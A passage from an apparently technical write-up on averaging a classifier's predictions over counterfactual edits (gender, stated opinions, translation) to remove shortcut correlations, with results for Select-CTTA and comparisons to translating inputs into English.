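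The optimal weight for a version is the share of its attribute value among training texts with the same relevant content. With these weights, the average is exactly the probability of the label given the content alone. The shares are usually unknown, so Matton and colleagues compare three substitutes:

- The uniform average gives every version the same weight.
- The neutral average puts all the weight on one version meant to carry no signal, such as a biography without any mention of gender.
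- The model-weighted average gives each version a weight proportional to the probability that the language model assigns to its text.

Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. In an ideal model, gender then shifts the log-odds by 2.9 nats in either direction:

| Paralegal, from content alone | Scored as a man | Scored as a woman | Uniform average | Optimal average |
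|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 97% | 52% | 60% |
| 90% | 32% | 99% | 66% | 90% |

The uniform average keeps the two biographies in the right order but moves both probabilities towards 50%. Any fixed weights would keep the order, because each version's log-odds equal the log-odds from the content plus a constant, so stronger evidence in the content raises every version's score and therefore the average. However, the average doesn't equal the probability from the content.

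Two measures capture this difference. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosive positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. Expected calibration error measures how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual share of positives. Matton and colleagues sort the predictions into 15 bins of equal width and take the difference between the average predicted probability and the actual share of positives in each bin. They then average these differences, weighted by the number of examples in each bin. Fixed weights give the best AUROC possible without the shortcut, but usually not the lowest calibration error.

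Model weights can achieve both only if the language model assigns realistic probabilities to texts and the edits differ only in the attribute. Matton and colleagues' procedure, Select-CTTA, uses the model weights if an unlabelled batch passes three checks, and the uniform average otherwise.

- **Strength:** Changing the attribute must shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 nats on average, for the pair of values that differ most. With a smaller shift, all weightings give similar predictions.
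- **Collapse:** The median weight of any one version must not exceed 0.8. A higher value may mean that the editor writes more natural text for one attribute value than for another.
- **Alignment:** The weights must follow the content. If the classifier associates women with paralegals, the female version should receive more weight when the biography sounds more like a paralegal's. The rank correlation must be at least 0.5.

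### Results for gender and stated opinions

Matton and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The other was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The shortcut there was a closing sentence in which the user called the solution correct or incorrect, or expressed uncertainty. In both tasks, the shortcut had a strength of 95% in training, as in the example above, and the test data reversed the correlation.

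The table shows averages over the six models after all-token training, in which the models learned to predict the input text as well as the label:

| | Biographies, AUROC | Biographies, calibration error | Maths, AUROC | Maths, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.062 | 0.894 |
| Neutral (attribute removed) | 0.919 | 0.079 | 0.659 | 0.312 |
| Uniform | 0.913 | 0.176 | 0.700 | 0.153 |
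| Model-weighted | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.745 | 0.141 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.725 | 0.152 |
| Balanced training, no correction | 0.938 | 0.067 | 0.688 | 0.132 |

Without correction, the models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 6% of the time. Select-CTTA nearly matched balanced training on the biographies and beat it on maths. Matton and colleagues suggest that the model weights themselves provide evidence, because the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence "I think this solution is correct" after a solution that looks correct.

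When the models had learned to predict only the label, the model weights were less reliable and Select-CTTA always chose the uniform average. This average matched balanced training on the biographies, with an AUROC of 0.945 for both, but reached only 0.676 on maths, compared with 0.791 for balanced training. At a shortcut strength of 75%, which corresponds to the XNLI mix, it reached 0.796 on maths, about the same as balanced training. The stronger shortcut had apparently kept the models from learning some of the maths, which averaging cannot restore.

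After all-token training, the uniform average ranked solutions well, with an AUROC of 0.700, but labelled only 51.9% of them correctly. In the training data, "unsure" was 19 times as common with correct solutions as with incorrect ones, and so was the opinion that the solution was correct. Two of the three versions therefore push the average towards "correct". In an ideal model, the average would fall below 50% only if the content made the solution less than about 13% likely to be correct. The same skew explains why using the "unsure" version alone gave a calibration error of 0.447. Because the ranking is intact, a developer could correct the labels by using a small labelled sample to adjust the decision threshold.

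The maths edits were exact because a rule replaced one sentence. The evidence from biographies is weaker. Few paralegals in the source data are men, so the same model, Claude Opus, had already edited at least 456 of the 582 biographies in the reversed test. The method might do worse on biographies written entirely by people.

Removing the shortcut also lowers performance when the test data have the same correlation as the training data. On such data, the uncorrected models had an AUROC of 0.988 on biographies and 0.961 on maths, compared with 0.921 and 0.725 for Select-CTTA.

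Matton and colleagues also tried a correction that resembles the prior correction but estimates each attribute value's effect from the model's average predictions on unlabelled test texts. On the reversed test it reached only 0.550 on biographies and 0.436 on maths. The method treats any difference in average predictions between men and women as bias, although the two groups had different label mixes. Matton and colleagues did not test a correction based on the known training shares. In an ideal model, that correction would match the optimal average with a single pass and no edits, so a developer with a table of the training data would find this comparison the most useful.

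### Translation as the editor

For a language shortcut, the editor would be a translation system. The classifier would score a French review and its English translation, and the developer would average the two scores. Matton and colleagues did not test this, but their theory indicates which parts should work.

The uniform average is the most promising. In the XNLI mix, a pair that is 70% likely to be a contradiction scores 44% in French and 88% in English, which average to 66%. If neutral pairs are excluded, the average is never off by more than about five points, because the skew is much milder than in the experiments above. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would remove this error, since the French and English constants are equal and opposite and so cancel.

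Model weights would probably fail for translations. They require versions whose probabilities differ only because of the attribute, but translation also changes length and phrasing. Every token lowers a text's probability, so if the French version is ten tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 3 nats, the English version gets about e³⁰ times the weight. The collapse check should detect this and select the uniform average. Encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R don't provide such text probabilities.

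Another assumption is that edited texts look like training texts, but translations, including those by recent language models, carry recognisable traces. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) found in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* that classifiers trained on human translations also recognised 78% to 100% of the translations by Gemini and Llama, depending on the language. Most of these passages were about 2,000 tokens long, so a short translated review would contain fewer traces.

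Traces of translation matter because the average prediction would combine original French with translated English for a French review, but original English with translated French for an English one. If the classifier reacts to signs of translation, the result still depends on the original language. Replacing the original with a back-translation would make the versions more alike but would add further errors.

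The theory also assumes that the classifier works equally well on every version. If it works much better in English than in Swahili, a uniform average of the two gives the unreliable Swahili score half the weight. With six languages, the method needs five translations and six classifier runs for every text.

### Translating every input into one language

Translating every text into English corresponds to the neutral average and needs at most one translation per text. However, a classifier trained on the skewed XNLI set adds 1.1 nats towards contradiction for English text, so after translation it treats all languages alike but predicts too many contradictions in each. A single prior correction using the label shares in the English training data removes this bias.

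Translation can reduce accuracy. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, fine-tuned XLM-R on English data and tested it on many languages, with and without translating the test texts into English. Translation lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 79.3% on XNLI and from 60.6% to 58.0% on Amazon reviews. They attribute the larger drop on Amazon reviews partly to the task requiring less understanding. Sentiment is fairly easy to recognise in any language, so translation errors outweigh the benefit of classifying English text.

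Better translation improved accuracy without changing the classifier. Artetxe and colleagues adapted the translation system to the task's texts and had it translate whole examples instead of single sentences. This raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, an English-only encoder, from 79.9% to 83.8% on XNLI but only from 57.6% to 58.3% on reviews. Also training RoBERTa on back-translated English, to prepare it for translated text, raised XNLI accuracy to 85.9%, but that requires retraining.

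Newer generative models give mixed results. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions about short passages, either in the original language or entirely in English. For Urdu and Yoruba, using English raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 46% to 85% and lowered its calibration error. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed at 44% to 45% for these languages and dropped from 69% to 65% for Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili. Developers therefore have to test whether English helps with their particular model and languages.

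Translation can also leave some language bias in place. Roy and colleagues got their best score in mixed-language search, 0.72, with translation. The score fell to 0.60 when they removed the answer originally written in the question's language, but only to 0.69 when they removed a random other answer. Perhaps the system translates matching words more consistently when the question and answer were originally in the same language.

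Translation adds considerable computation. The translation model that Artetxe and colleagues used has 3.3 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the classifier's main network, and it generates its output token by token. If the training shares are known and no cell is empty, prior correction is the better method to try first. It takes almost no computation, whereas translation lowered XLM-R's score on reviews by 2.6 points, more than the one point that XLM-R lost to the skew in the experiments by Jung and van der Plas. Translation becomes more attractive when the classifier is also weak in some of the languages, because rescaling its probabilities cannot fix that.
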